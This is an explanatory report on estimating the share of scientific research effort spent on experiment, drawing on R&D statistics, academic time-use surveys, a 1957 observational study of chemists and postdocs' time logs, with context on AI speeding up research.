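# Measuring the share of research effort spent on experiment, by scientific field

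## What counts as experiment, and four ways to measure its share

Scientific research consists partly of getting new data and partly of reading, reasoning, analysing and writing. The balance varies widely between fields. A pure mathematician may never run an experiment, while a cell biologist can spend much of a doctorate at the bench. No statistical office publishes this split, so anyone who wants a figure has to estimate it from data collected for other purposes: surveys of working hours, research budgets, lists of the tasks that make up a job, and evidence of what happened to research in 2020, when many laboratories closed.

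If AI greatly reduces the time and money that thinking takes, the rest of the work may limit how fast research can go. Economists and AI forecasters have used estimates of how much of research is not thinking to calculate how much science could speed up. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics and program search with biomedicine. In the first two, a computer can check a proposed solution at negligible cost, often immediately, and methods that generate and score many candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result settles only part of the question.

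*How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026) covers mathematics and software security, neither of which needs a laboratory. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that mathematics had probably accelerated. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in under a year, though the value of the extra work is hard to quantify. In cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of software, flaws credited to AI made up most of the rise in disclosures in 2026.

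Laboratory scientists give a different account. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experimentation and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The surveyors recruited through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. The percentages are also shares of scientists, not of effort, and bench work can be a laboratory's bottleneck whether it takes a tenth of the laboratory's hours or most of them. Policy discussion has nonetheless moved faster than measurement. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and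 engineers, ranks the validation of AI-generated ideas first among its questions for policymakers and science funders.

### Where experiment begins and ends

In this report, experiment means work that gets new data from the world or from a system under test, including preparing, running and tending physical trials, observations and test runs. This is broader than the schoolbook sense, in which the experimenter changes one thing and watches what happens to another. It doesn't cover everything experimental scientists do, since they also spend many hours at a desk.

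A telescope survey counts as experiment because it collects new data, even though astronomers cannot alter the galaxies they observe. An astronomer who later looks for patterns in the survey's archive is doing analysis.

Computer simulations are harder to classify. Simulating how a galaxy should evolve under known equations counts as reasoning, because it works out the consequences of the simulation's inputs. Running a program to study the program itself is an experiment, as when engineers train a neural network to see how well it performs. The distinction is partly a convention, because both are computations whose results may surprise the person who runs them.

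In a clinical trial, recruiting patients, giving the drug, taking samples and following patients up count as experiment. Writing the protocol and doing the statistical analysis do not, so the total cost of a trial includes both experiment and other work. The same division applies to an economist's field trial. If an economist picks half of a group of villages by lot, offers loans there, and sends interviewers to all of the villages, the interviewers' days count as experiment, just as a chemist's days at the bench do.

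Cleaning data does not count as experiment, since the data already exist. If the cleaning reveals a faulty sensor and someone retakes the readings, the work of retaking them does count.

This report counts designing an experiment as thinking, even when the design depends closely on the apparatus. NCSES, the statistics centre of the US National Science Foundation, draws a similar line in the instructions for its *Higher Education Research and Development Survey*, a yearly questionnaire on university research spending. Under those instructions, "a researcher would design an experiment, and a technician would run" it and help to analyse the results. This report counts physical preparation, such as mixing reagents or calibrating an instrument, as experiment.

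While cells grow, a student only has to visit to feed them, and may well write a thesis chapter in the meantime. A measure of labour hours counts only those visits, but a measure of calendar time counts the whole wait, which may be the longest part of the experiment.

### Research and development in official statistics

Government statistical offices worldwide measure research and development (R&D) using the definition in the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The manual defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", together with work to devise new applications of that knowledge. To qualify, an activity has to aim at new findings, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget,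 and lead to results that others could use or reproduce. None of these criteria requires an experiment, so a historian's or a philosopher's project can meet all of them.

The OECD divides R&D into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on knowledge from research and practical experience, and adds to it, to make new products or processes or improve existing ones.

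The OECD classifies projects as basic research, applied research or experimental development chiefly by the expected use of their results, whatever method the researchers follow, so a country's spending on experimental development is not an estimate of its spending on experiments. The OECD's examples of experimental development include historians who design a museum exhibit from earlier findings and a start-up company that develops the business case for a piece of software. Neither involves an experiment. Experiments also fall under the other two categories. Researchers who probe the electrical properties of graphene with a scanning tunnelling microscope are doing basic research, as are those who vary the objects that first graders use in mathematics lessons and then measure what the children have learned. Researchers who plant experimental forests with altered spacing between the trees,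 to slow the spread of disease, are doing applied research. Some experimental development does involve experiments, and NCSES gives clinical tests of a new chicken pox vaccine as an example.

Basic research is no better as a proxy for thinking, because the OECD defines it as "experimental or theoretical work", which includes both experimental and theoretical particle physics.

R&D totals leave out much experiment. The OECD treats routine mapping, weather recording, geological surveying and astronomical observations as general-purpose data collection and excludes them. It includes detector data from a scattering experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because physicists collect them for research. An economist who studies long-term unemployment with the regular labour force survey must exclude the survey's cost, but one who interviews people in a single region with original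 techniques can include the interviews. By convention, phases 1 to 3 of clinical trials, which come before a drug is approved, count as R&D, while phase 4, which follows approval, counts only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance. Two fields that do the same amount of observing can therefore report quite different amounts of R&D.

### Hours, money, tasks and elapsed time

Research effort can mean several things, and each gives experiment a different share.

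*Hours* are the most direct measure of what people do. The relevant hours are bench time, the time a person spends physically carrying out experiments, including preparation and clean-up, in laboratories, at field sites or on hospital wards. Bench time excludes periods when the apparatus runs unattended. The figures come from time-use studies, in which people recall how they divided their week, keep a diary, or answer a prompt at random moments.

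*Money* can measure people and machines in one unit, which hours cannot do, but accountants classify spending by what the institution bought. The NCSES form has lines for salaries, software, equipment, payments passed on to other organisations, other direct costs such as travel and supplies, and indirect costs, but none for experiments. A technician who runs samples all day and a theorist who never enters the laboratory both appear under salaries. An analyst can use equipment and supplies as a rough proxy for experiment, but this leaves out the people who use them and includes some equipment used for analysis. Alternatively, the analyst can divide salaries according to how people spend their time, but this requires a time-use study.

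To measure the share by *tasks*, an analyst lists the tasks in a research occupation's job description, marks those with some property, such as needing physical presence, and divides the number marked by the total. The OECD has lists that can serve as an example, though it wrote them to help offices classify staff. Of nine typical tasks of researchers, one mentions experiments and another includes gathering data, so the share is 11% or 22%, depending on whether gathering data counts. Of ten typical tasks of technicians, four are plainly experiment: carrying out experiments and tests, operating research equipment, preparing materials for experiments, and conducting surveys and interviews. Three more are at least partly experiment, so the share is between 40% and 70%. This method counts each task once, whether it takes a morning a year or most of every week. The result also depends on how the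 list is divided, since splitting "preparing scientific papers and reports" into two entries would lower the researchers' share without changing anyone's work.

*Elapsed time* runs from the start of a project to its result, including the waiting. Of the four measures, it comes closest to showing how soon an answer could arrive. It is hard to divide between experiment and thinking because the two overlap, as when a team analyses one batch of samples while the next one grows. If every month with an experiment under way counts as experiment, the months of experiment and the months of thinking can add up to more than the length of the project. A stricter count would include only the months in which only an unfinished experiment held up the result. That requires knowing which tasks were waiting for which others, and an ordinary project timetable does not record this.

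### Whose effort, and divided by what

Two further choices move every figure, and published summaries often leave them out.

The measured share of experiment depends partly on whose effort is counted. Heads of laboratories tend to plan, write and supervise, while students and technicians do the bench work, so a survey of professors will find much less experiment than a survey of their whole teams. The OECD classifies R&D staff as researchers, technicians or other supporting staff by the tasks they actually perform, not by job title, and it counts doctoral students engaged in R&D as researchers. An average over the OECD's "researchers" may therefore combine professors who do no bench work with students who do it all day, and still omit technicians.

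The other is the denominator, which can be all work or research only. For example, a lecturer who works 50 hours a week, with 20 on research and 8 of those at the bench, spends 16% of their working time and 40% of their research time on experiment. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees the 16% without its denominator could easily mistake the lecturer for a mostly theoretical scientist, when the figure is low because of teaching and administration.

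R&D statistics address the same problem by using full-time equivalents, which the OECD defines as the hours a person actually spends on R&D divided by the hours conventionally worked in the same period. Someone in a full-time post who spends 30% of the year on R&D counts as 0.3. This separates research from other work, but not experiment from the rest of research. Universities seem to find even this simpler split hard to report. In the NCSES (2025) survey for fiscal year 2024, 4.8% of the 925 institutions did not respond, but 22.9% left the question on full-time equivalents unanswered.

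### One laboratory, five shares

The laboratory in this example and all its figures are invented. It has seven members, including two postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts who recently finished a doctorate). To keep the arithmetic simple, all seven spend all their working hours on research.

| | People | Weekly hours each | Bench hours each | Total hours | Total bench hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
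| Lab head | 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Postdocs | 2 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Doctoral students | 3 | 45 | 25 | 135 | 75 |
| Technician | 1 | 40 | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| Whole team | 7 | | | 325 | 147 |

The laboratory spends $180,000 of its $1 million budget on equipment and supplies, and another $240,000 on wages for hours at the bench. A typical project lasts 24 months, and experiments are under way in 15 of them.

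| Measure | Experiment | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of the lab head | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Money, equipment and supplies only | $180,000 | $1,000,000 | 18% |
| Money, with bench wages added | $420,000 | $1,000,000 | 42% |
| Hours of the whole team | 147 | 325 | 45% |
| Elapsed time | 15 months | 24 months | 63% |

Every row describes the same laboratory. Interviewing only its head would give 0%, and using only its accounts would probably give 18%. Bench wages make up the whole difference between 18% and 42%, but the accounts don't separate them from other salaries. A survey of "researchers" might leave out the technician, which would lower the team's share from 45% to 40%. The table has no row for tasks because that share depends on a list of tasks that someone would first have to write.

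The difference between staff hours and elapsed time matters most when forecasting faster research, because one can fall without the other. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, described laboratories where robots and AI run experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. If the invented laboratory bought such a robot, it took over 100 of the 147 weekly bench hours, and the staff spent the freed time on analysis, bench time would drop from 45% of the team's hours to 14%. The project would still depend on experiment as much as before, and if the cells still needed weeks to grow, the 15 months might hardly shrink. How much laboratories can automate depends on the kind of experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that automation so far covers mostly some chemistry experiments,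 and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

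## Surveys of the academic working week

Of the four measures, hours have the longest record, at least for academics. Universities, funders and economists have surveyed academics about their working week for decades, mostly to learn how much time is left for research after teaching and administration. Nearly all of these surveys treat research as a single item, so they provide the total research hours needed to calculate the share spent on experiment, but not the hours spent on experiment.

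### Why most surveys stop at "research"

British universities survey their staff's time mainly for accounting. Under a national system, the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC), each university divides its costs between teaching, research and other activities. The University of St Andrews uses its time survey to allocate academic salaries that it cannot assign directly (University of St Andrews, 2025). Under its *Guidance for completion of the web-based Time Allocation Survey (TAS)* (2025), academics fill in the form from memory at the end of each four-month period, and may have to split a single meeting between teaching and several kinds of research.

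The detail the accountants want about research is who pays for it. LSHTM, a London university specialising in public health, gives its staff the example of a colleague who enters 80% of their time under "Research Council work". The Office for Students' *Latest TRAC data*, for 2023–24, likewise breaks research costs down by sponsor. Staff therefore record a day spent sequencing samples and a day spent writing the paper in the same category if the same funder pays for both.

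Surveys with other purposes have also had little reason to separate experiment from other research. The largest American ones were designed to measure the burden of grant administration. The UK Government's *UK research and innovation workforce survey 2024 report* describes the newest British one, which covers people in companies as well as universities and asks about involvement in basic research, applied research and experimental development. Among those with doctorates, 76% reported some basic research and 83% some applied research. Like R&D statistics, these percentages don't measure how many people run experiments.

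### Professors at large American universities

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey of US professors. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, collected 262,343 email addresses of people with "professor" in their title at the 158 institutions with the largest research budgets. Between October 2022 and March 2023, they invited a random half of the people in each combination of field and rank. Of the 130,785 invited, 4,357 (3.3%) completed the survey. The analysis covers only professors who expected to do some research.

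The professors estimated their average weekly hours over the next five years, then divided those hours by percentage among six categories. The researchers asked about the future to capture each professor's normal pattern rather than the peculiarities of a particular year. The average estimate was 49.1 hours a week.

| Category | Average share of working hours |
|---|---|
| Research, including supervising others | 37% |
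| Teaching or advising outside one's own research | 27% |
| Administration and committees | 16% |
| Fundraising for one's own research | 9% |
| Clinical or medical practice | 4% |
| Everything else, such as consulting | 7% |

The share of the week that professors expected to spend on research had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so shares of 15% or 60% were not unusual.

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used the same survey to estimate how productive researchers believe themselves to be, and reported the time in hours. Their sample of 4,003 is slightly smaller because they dropped professors who reported no salary from their main institution. These professors expected to work 48.6 hours a week on average: 18.5 on research, 4.5 on fundraising, 7.5 on administration and 18.1 on teaching and other work. The median for fundraising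 was only 2.65 hours, so a minority of heavy fundraisers pulls up the average. Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, looked only at the 2,640 professors who expected to do some fundraising, and reported averages of 19.5 hours of research and 7 of fundraising.

### Differences by field, institution and rank

Myers and colleagues plotted how professors in each field divide their working time and found considerable variation, some of it in fundraising. Comparing the full sample with the 2,640 fundraisers suggests that about 70% of professors in engineering, mathematics and related fields expected to spend time raising money, against about half of those in the humanities. One would expect this difference if fields with costly equipment and large teams depend more on grants, although the engineering group also includes mathematicians, who need little equipment.

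The type of institution matters at least as much. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) quotes a survey of 23,824 full-time faculty at 417 American colleges and universities. During teaching semesters, faculty spent 10.7 hours a week on research and scholarly writing at public universities, 14.5 at private universities, and less than 6 at four-year colleges. These figures are well below Myers and colleagues' 18.5 hours, partly because they leave out the summer and partly because Myers and colleagues chose the institutions that spend most on research. Times Higher Education reported on a British survey of more than 18,000 academics in which those at the most research-intensive universities spent over half their time on research, twice the share at younger universities.

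Research time also varies by type of contract within a single institution. According to Inside Iowa State's *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (2019), tenured and tenure-track faculty reported a 54.8-hour week in 2018, with 21.6 hours, or 39%, spent on scholarship, research and creative work. Fixed-term faculty worked 49.1 hours and spent three-quarters of that time on teaching.

Older academics generally report spending less time on research. In a 2016 survey by the journal *Nature*, as Chemistry World reported, researchers spent an average of 38% of their time on research. Those under 35 spent more than half, and those aged 45 or older less than 30%. Myers and colleagues found a similar pattern around tenure, when a US professor gains a permanent post. Time spent on research and fundraising fell over the following ten years, and a rise in administration, teaching and other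 duties matched about 80% of the fall. They surveyed professors only once, so the comparison is between different people at different career stages, not the same people over time.

The *Nature* average of 38% and the 37% from Myers and colleagues measure different things. The *Nature* survey had separate categories for writing papers (16% of working time), grant applications (10%), administration and data storage (16%), and teaching (20%). Myers and colleagues had no category for writing papers, so professors presumably counted it as research. The third survey in the table below, of American lead investigators with federal grants, counted both papers and proposals as research.

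| Survey | Who answered | "Research" | Writing papers | Grant applications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and colleagues | US professors | 37% | in "research" | 9% | 46% |
| *Nature* 2016, from Chemistry World | Researchers, including under-35s | 38% | 16% | 10% | 64% |
| Schneider, Ness and colleagues (2014), in *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* | Lead investigators with US federal grants | 50% | in "research" | in "research" | 50% |

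When the same items are counted, the *Nature* respondents spent a much larger share of their time on research than the professors did. The *Nature* survey included younger researchers, which probably explains some of the gap.

Scientists outside universities also have more time for research. In an early survey of life scientists, the National Academies' *The World of Biological Research* reported that 6,125 university scientists spent about half of their working time on research, while 3,054 employed elsewhere spent about 70%. Teaching accounted for most of the difference, taking a quarter to a third of the university scientists' time and about 3% of the others'. Physicians outside universities were an exception, spending only about half of their time on research and a sixth on patients.

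### Grant applications and administration

Some of the time that academics call research goes on paperwork. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US federal agencies and the institutions they fund, has surveyed lead investigators about this several times. In early 2012 Schneider and colleagues asked 53,428 of them to divide the time they had spent on federally funded research. The main analysis covers 13,453 people, who gave these averages:

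| Activity | Share of time on federally funded research |
|---|---|
| Active research | 57.7% |
| Preparing proposals | 15.4% |
| Administration after the award | 13.6% |
| Preparing reports | 7.6% |
| Administration before the award | 5.7% |

The last four rows add up to the survey's best-known result, that investigators spent 42% of their research time on requirements. This was roughly 15% of their total working time, because they spent about half their working time on research and about 73% of that on federal projects. The 42% share has been stable. The 2005 survey also gave 42%, and VCU (2020), a public university in Virginia, reported 44.6% for its own investigators in a later round.

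Experimental work involves some of the heaviest paperwork. Only a quarter of the investigators dealt with the rules on animal research, but almost 80% of those who did said that compliance took substantial time away from active research. About 70% of those who dealt with the rules on human subjects said the same. Slides from the National Academies on these surveys also list working outside physics and mathematics among the factors associated with a heavier load. A biologist may therefore have less time for the research itself than a mathematician with the same research hours.

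Writing a proposal takes scientific thought, so the boundary between paperwork and research is uncertain. In a survey of 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists, von Hippel and von Hippel found that the average proposal took the lead investigator 116 hours and the other investigators 55 hours between them. They told respondents to include background reading and data analysis. For someone with 14.5 hours a week for research, 116 hours is eight weeks of research time. Myers cites a later finding from the federal surveys that about 38% of the time spent on proposals contributes directly to scholarship. Applying that share to the 2012 figures would raise active research from 58% to about 64% and reduce requirements by the same amount.

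Myers's own analysis is consistent with this. Among professors who expected similar amounts of grant money, those with more teaching and administration planned significantly less research, but those who planned more fundraising did not. One explanation is that fundraising improves ideas and so encourages further research, though Myers warns that the data cannot rule out other causes.

Research Professional News reported figures from the University and College Union's 2016 survey of 18,000 academics in Britain. Academics employed only to do research spent 7% of their time on general administration, 13% on meetings, 7% on supervising postgraduates, 6% on writing grants, and 7% on peer review and dealing with funders. That leaves at most 60% for everything else, including experiments, reading, analysis and writing papers.

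### Memory, exaggeration and low response

None of these surveys observed anyone at work. Schneider and colleagues asked in January 2012 about the academic year 2010–11, so some respondents had to recall weeks more than a year earlier. Myers and colleagues asked about the next five years, which avoided errors of memory, but professors may have overestimated how much time they would have for research. Myers calls the answers "unverified forecasts".

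Many people suspect that academics overstate their hours. If they do so evenly across all activities, the error changes the hours but not the shares. A professor who works 45 hours, reports 50 and gives 37% to research will appear to do 18.5 hours of research instead of 16.7, but the 37% will still be right. Myers thinks it plausible that the errors are spread evenly. Uneven errors would distort the shares too, because the percentages have to add up to 100 and anyone who exaggerates administration must understate something else. Respondents to a survey about administrative burden have a motive to exaggerate it, so Myers treats the 38% of proposal time that contributes to scholarship as a minimum.

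In the only direct check on honesty, Myers and colleagues compared the salaries respondents reported with public records at 89 institutions. The correlation was 0.75, and the two figures differed by less than 30% for about three-quarters of the people they matched. Some mismatches came from records for different years or from errors in matching names. The result suggests that most people answered with care, but professors know their salaries much better than the hours they will spend on research in 2027.

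Low response can also bias a survey, because people who answer may differ from those who don't. Physics Today's *Nature poll finds many researchers consider quitting* describes a poll that accompanied an article about the frustrations of young researchers. Nearly 40% of respondents worked more than 60 hours a week. Frustrated readers who worked long hours had an obvious reason to take part, so the figure is a poor guide to researchers in general.

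The survey by Myers and colleagues is easier to check for bias, despite its 3.3% response rate, because they chose whom to invite and could compare respondents with non-respondents. The two groups had similar records of publications and grants, and respondents' institutions had only 4–6% less research funding. Medicine was the exception, with medical and health scientists making up 44% of non-respondents but only 28% of respondents. The researchers suspect that professors who mainly treat patients saw little point in a survey about research. If so, the medical respondents probably do more research than their colleagues.

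Bertolotti and colleagues describe a further test. The team had randomly varied the number of reminders and the reward for taking part, such as entry into a lottery for a gift card. The reminders and rewards brought in some people who would otherwise have ignored the survey. If these people had differed much from the willing respondents, the answers should have shifted with the rewards and reminders, but the researchers found little evidence of that. The test cannot show how the great majority, who never responded, would have answered.

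### The people missing from the surveys

The surveys mostly leave out the people who do experiments, which is a larger problem for estimating experimental effort than any of these errors. Myers and colleagues invited only people with "professor" in their title, and acknowledge that they missed staff scientists. Schneider and colleagues surveyed lead investigators and removed postdocs from the main analysis. Queen Mary University of London requires all academic staff to complete its *Time Allocated Survey*, but requires research staff to do so only if they contribute to teaching, which exempts any postdoc who works full-time at the bench.

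Some evidence suggests that these omissions matter. In The Scientist's *Snapshot*, a small poll of 347 readers, 55% said they spent less time doing experiments than five years earlier, and 37% said they spent more time planning them. The magazine wondered whether graduate students were making up the difference. Surveys of younger researchers could help answer this, but they also tend to put all research time in a single category. Scientific American's *Extreme Workloads Plague Scientists at the Start of Their Careers* reports on 650 early-career researchers in 12 countries, some of whom had as little as 20 hours a week for research in working weeks that could exceed 50 hours. It is unknown how many of those 20 hours they spent at the bench.

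Readers often take "research" to mean laboratory work. Chemistry World (2016) summarised the *Nature* survey by saying that researchers aged 45 or older spend less than a third of their working life "on lab work". But the figure was for research, and a theoretical chemist's research may involve no laboratory work.

The surveys show roughly how much time academics have for research, and how this varies with their institution, contract and age, but they give only a loose upper limit on the time spent on experiment. Schneider and colleagues defined active research as reviewing literature, designing studies, running experiments, collecting and analysing data, writing up and publishing. Together these took 58% of investigators' time on federal projects, so running experiments and collecting data must have taken less than that, but the share could have been 50% or 5%.

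Myers and colleagues came closest to asking about the content of the work. They had professors place their research on a scale from 0 (generating theories) to 10 (testing them), and the average was 4.7. But researchers can test a theory without an experiment, as an economist might with old tax records.

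## Time at the bench compared with analysis and writing

A few studies divide research time into activities such as running experiments, analysing data, reading and writing. The largest dates from 1957, when observers in American companies made two rounds a day and noted what each chemist was doing. The later ones are much smaller: a poll of about 95 neuroscientists, a magazine's survey of 347 readers, and the time logs of three biologists.

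### Observing chemists at random moments

In the 1950s the US National Science Foundation asked a group at the Case Institute of Technology whether operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations run, could improve the circulation of scientific information. Halbert and Ackoff (1959), in *An Operations Research Study of the Dissemination of Scientific Information*, explain that they had no acceptable measure of scientific productivity, so they looked for ways to give scientists more time for research. To do this, they had to find out how scientists already spent their time.

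They adapted a method called ratio delay, in which an observer looks at people at random moments and notes what they are doing. If 234 of 1,000 observations show someone using equipment, the best estimate is that people spend 23.4% of their time doing so. Nobody has to remember how they spent a week or a year, and researchers can estimate the likely error from the number of observations. With 18,000 independent observations, an estimate of 23.4% would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. When the group presented the work, Ackoff argued that observation gives different and more reliable data than asking people about their own behaviour, according to the conference's *Summary of Discussion*.

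Halbert and Ackoff traced randomly chosen members of the American Chemical Society to their workplaces, then had observers record everyone who worked as a chemist in the same area. Between July and October 1957, the observers made about 25,000 observations of some 1,500 chemists at 45 companies and in 5 university groups. Four companies refused to take part. The observers were local staff, mostly chemists from the group they observed, and made one round each morning and one each afternoon for nine days. They did not record technicians or laboratory assistants.

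The preliminary results cover only the industrial chemists, with about 18,000 observations.

| Activity | Examples | Average share | Range across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific communication | Reading, writing or discussing technical matters | 33.4% | 15.7–61.4% |
| Using equipment | Titrating a solution, recording readings | 23.4% | 0–70.1% |
| Business communication | Staff meetings, discussing prices | 10.4% | 0.8–40.0% |
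| Personal and social | Coffee breaks, talk about the weather | 9.8% | 0–33.6% |
| Treating data | Calculating averages, drawing graphs | 6.4% | 0–31.6% |
| Setting up and maintaining equipment | Calibrating a meter | 6.2% | 0–25.9% |
| Thinking or planning alone | Designing an experiment | 6.0% | 0–25.6% |
| Miscellaneous | Waiting, walking in the halls | 4.4% | 0–13.6% |

The chemists spent 29.6% of their working time on experiment, which includes both setting up equipment and using it. Halbert and Ackoff's figure of 36% also includes the treatment of data, and they contrasted it with the 44% spent on scientific and business communication. Experiment's share rises to 39% if the total includes only the five scientific activities.

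According to the observers' instructions, the two equipment categories would "account for most of the observations", but they accounted for less than a third. Observers influenced by this prediction would have recorded too much equipment use, so this bias cannot explain the low figure. The observers also had to fill in an extra form every time they recorded scientific communication, which gave them no reason to exaggerate its frequency.

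The observers worked only during normal hours, so they missed any reading or writing that chemists did at home, and experiment may have taken up less than 29.6% of all working hours. The share for whole teams was probably higher, because the observations left out technicians. A chemist who worked out a problem while titrating counted as using equipment. Chemists in the same group also tended to do the same things at the same time, which made the observations less independent and the margin of error wider than the simple calculation gives.

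Groups also varied widely around the averages. During half of the study period, no observation of one group found anyone using equipment, while in another group 70% of observations did. Chance explains some of this difference, but probably not most of it, since nine rounds of observing a five-person group yield at most 45 observations. Group size, which ranged from 5 to 111 chemists, made little difference to how the chemists spent their time.

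Halbert and Ackoff also tested whether communication displaced bench work. Because the shares add up to 100%, a group that spent 50% of its time on scientific communication, instead of the average 33.4%, would have a quarter less time for everything else. If all other activities shrank in proportion, equipment use would fall from 23.4% to about 17.6%. In practice, equipment use tended to fall further, though Halbert and Ackoff did not consider any of the relationships they had found so far strong.

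Mortimer Taube, another participant at the conference, objected to treating research time as a measure of success. He said that if time were all that mattered, the best policy would be to abolish publications and information services so that scientists could spend all their time in the laboratory. Halbert replied that productivity did not mean time in the laboratory, and that communication and thinking also contributed to it.

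The Case researchers later extended the work to physicists. *The Use of Random Alarm Devices in Studying Scientists' Reading Behavior* (Martin, 1962) describes a device that scientists carried, which sounded at random moments to signal when to record an observation. The researchers observed about 2,200 chemists and physicists across two field studies, according to *The Dissemination and Use of Recorded Scientific Information*, a later article on the project.

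### Talking, reading and writing

The industrial chemists communicated about science mostly by talking. Discussion took 10.3% of their working time, and asking, telling and listening took another 9.2%. They spent 7.2% reading and 5.0% writing. Much of this reading and writing involved letters, memos and internal reports. Reading articles took only 2.6%, or about an hour in a 40-hour week. Even if the chemists read as much again at home, they would have spent far less time reading than experimenting.

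Reading also took little time in a group of projects that involved no bench work. Allen and Andrien (1965), in *Time Allocation Among Three Technical Information Channels*, followed eight teams working on US government contracts, two to each problem. The problems included a large antenna for communicating with spacecraft and a vehicle to explore the Moon, but the teams produced studies rather than hardware. Engineers filled in daily forms, which had no category for experiment. Analysis and design took 78% of the time in the teams that the government's technical monitors rated higher, and 71% in the others. Searching the literature took about 5% in both groups, and consulting experts outside the team took 7% to 9%.

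Some engineers did not always keep up their forms. Together with the Case results, however, the forms suggest that the part of research that isn't experiment is mostly design, analysis and conversation, with only a little reading of published work.

### Collecting data and analysing it

The industrial chemists of 1957 spent about a fifth as much time on data treatment as on experiment. In some fields today, the time spent on each is much closer. Pearson Lab's *Time allocation in neuroscience research* describes a poll prompted by a claim in some teaching notes that neuroscientists spend more time on data analysis than on any other research activity. The author had no evidence for the claim, so asked colleagues in a neuroscience centre and a neurobiology department to answer a one-question survey and left the link open to other neuroscientists. About 95 people responded.

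They divided the research process into six parts: experimental design, piloting (small trial runs), data collection, data analysis, writing up results, and the review process. The total therefore leaves out teaching and administration. The median share was 26% for data analysis and 24% for data collection.

This is weak evidence that analysis takes longer than experiment. The sample was small and self-selected, and answers varied more for these two activities than for any other, so a few more responses could have reversed their order. Piloting also produces new data and counts as experiment. Adding it to data collection would probably put experiment ahead of analysis.

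The result also depends on which neuroscientists answered. The author suspected that brain imaging takes less time for data collection and more for analysis than molecular neuroscience, but the poll did not ask about subfields. Respondents who spent more time on design tended to report less time on both collection and analysis. The author suggested that careful design might save work later, but warned that the pattern could be spurious.

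Two biologists' time logs show how much the balance can vary between people with the same job title. In late 2018, Elisa Granato, a microbial ecologist in Oxford, and Christoph Ziegenhain, who worked on single-cell genomics in Stockholm, were both first-year postdocs. They recorded their activities with an app, one for 6 weeks and the other for 11, in sessions as short as 30 seconds, and sorted the sessions into 12 categories. They reported the results in *Days in the Life of a Postdoc* (2022).

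| Share of working hours, including breaks | Granato | Ziegenhain |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | 25% | 32% |
| Data analysis | 8% | 32% |
| Writing | 16% | 3% |

Granato spent three times as long on laboratory work as on analysis, while Ziegenhain, whose research had a large computational component, spent equal time on each. They also spent different amounts of time writing, partly because Granato happened to be writing up a paper during those weeks and Ziegenhain was not.

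The logs are more precise than recollections. The two postdocs switched tasks dozens of times a day, and their median uninterrupted session lasted less than an hour for every activity except seminars. Few people could accurately remember such a week. But the logs do not record how long an experiment ran unattended, as when Granato's bacteria grew overnight.

### Time spent on research software

Computational work is especially hard to divide because writing software can serve almost any purpose. A programmer may be controlling an instrument, cleaning data, building a simulation or testing the program itself. Only some of this is experiment, and we can't tell how much if it is all recorded as "software".

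*How time is spent* presents results from a 2022 survey of research software engineers, who combine programming with knowledge of a scientific field. The survey asked how much time they spent on software development, research, management, teaching and other activities, and how much they would like to spend on each. The published plots cover eight countries and the world as a whole.

Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (none of their time) to 10 (all of it). These ratings cannot be read as percentages, because a respondent's answers need not add up to a fixed total. A respondent could reasonably choose 6 for both software and research if the software was part of the research. The survey can therefore show whether engineers want to do more or less programming, but it cannot be used to estimate how they divide research between experiment and analysis.

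### Bench work over a career

Scientists tend to spend less time at the bench as they become more senior. Granato and Ziegenhain repeated their exercise in their fifth year as postdocs, with Sofia van Moorsel, a plant ecologist in Zurich at the same career stage. The three tracked a combined 84 weeks and published the results in *Days in the Life of a Senior Postdoc* (2024).

Laboratory work had fallen from 25% to about 18% of Granato's working hours, and from 32% to 27% of Ziegenhain's. Based on their average working weeks, this is a drop from roughly 11 hours a week to 7 for Granato, and from 16 to 14 for Ziegenhain. Laboratory work was still the largest single use of time for both.

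As their bench work declined, Ziegenhain and Granato both spent much more of their time on administration, reading, and teaching or supervision. Only Ziegenhain, who became a junior group leader during this period, also spent much more on meetings, emails and writing, and less on data analysis. Ziegenhain's share of time spent on meetings roughly quadrupled, to about 14%, and the share spent on teaching and supervision grew about sixfold. Granato became an independent research fellow, a more senior position with similar daily tasks, and spent about 7% of the time in meetings.

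The longer logs also cast some doubt on the size of the fall. All three biologists alternated between intensive laboratory work, lasting from a few weeks to several months, and periods with little or none. The earlier logs covered only 6 and 11 weeks, too short to show this pattern, and may have covered unusually busy periods at the bench for the two postdocs. Granato and colleagues also stress that their schedules do not represent postdocs in general. Van Moorsel's research sometimes required long, uninterrupted blocks of field work, and childcare kept the working week close to 43 hours.

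In the poll of The Scientist's readers, 55% reported spending less time on experiments than five years earlier, which fits the same pattern. Grimwade's *A Week in a Scientist's Life* also reports that respondents worked an average of 52 hours a week. Experiments, writing and reading together took more than half of that, while grant applications and administration took only about 5%.

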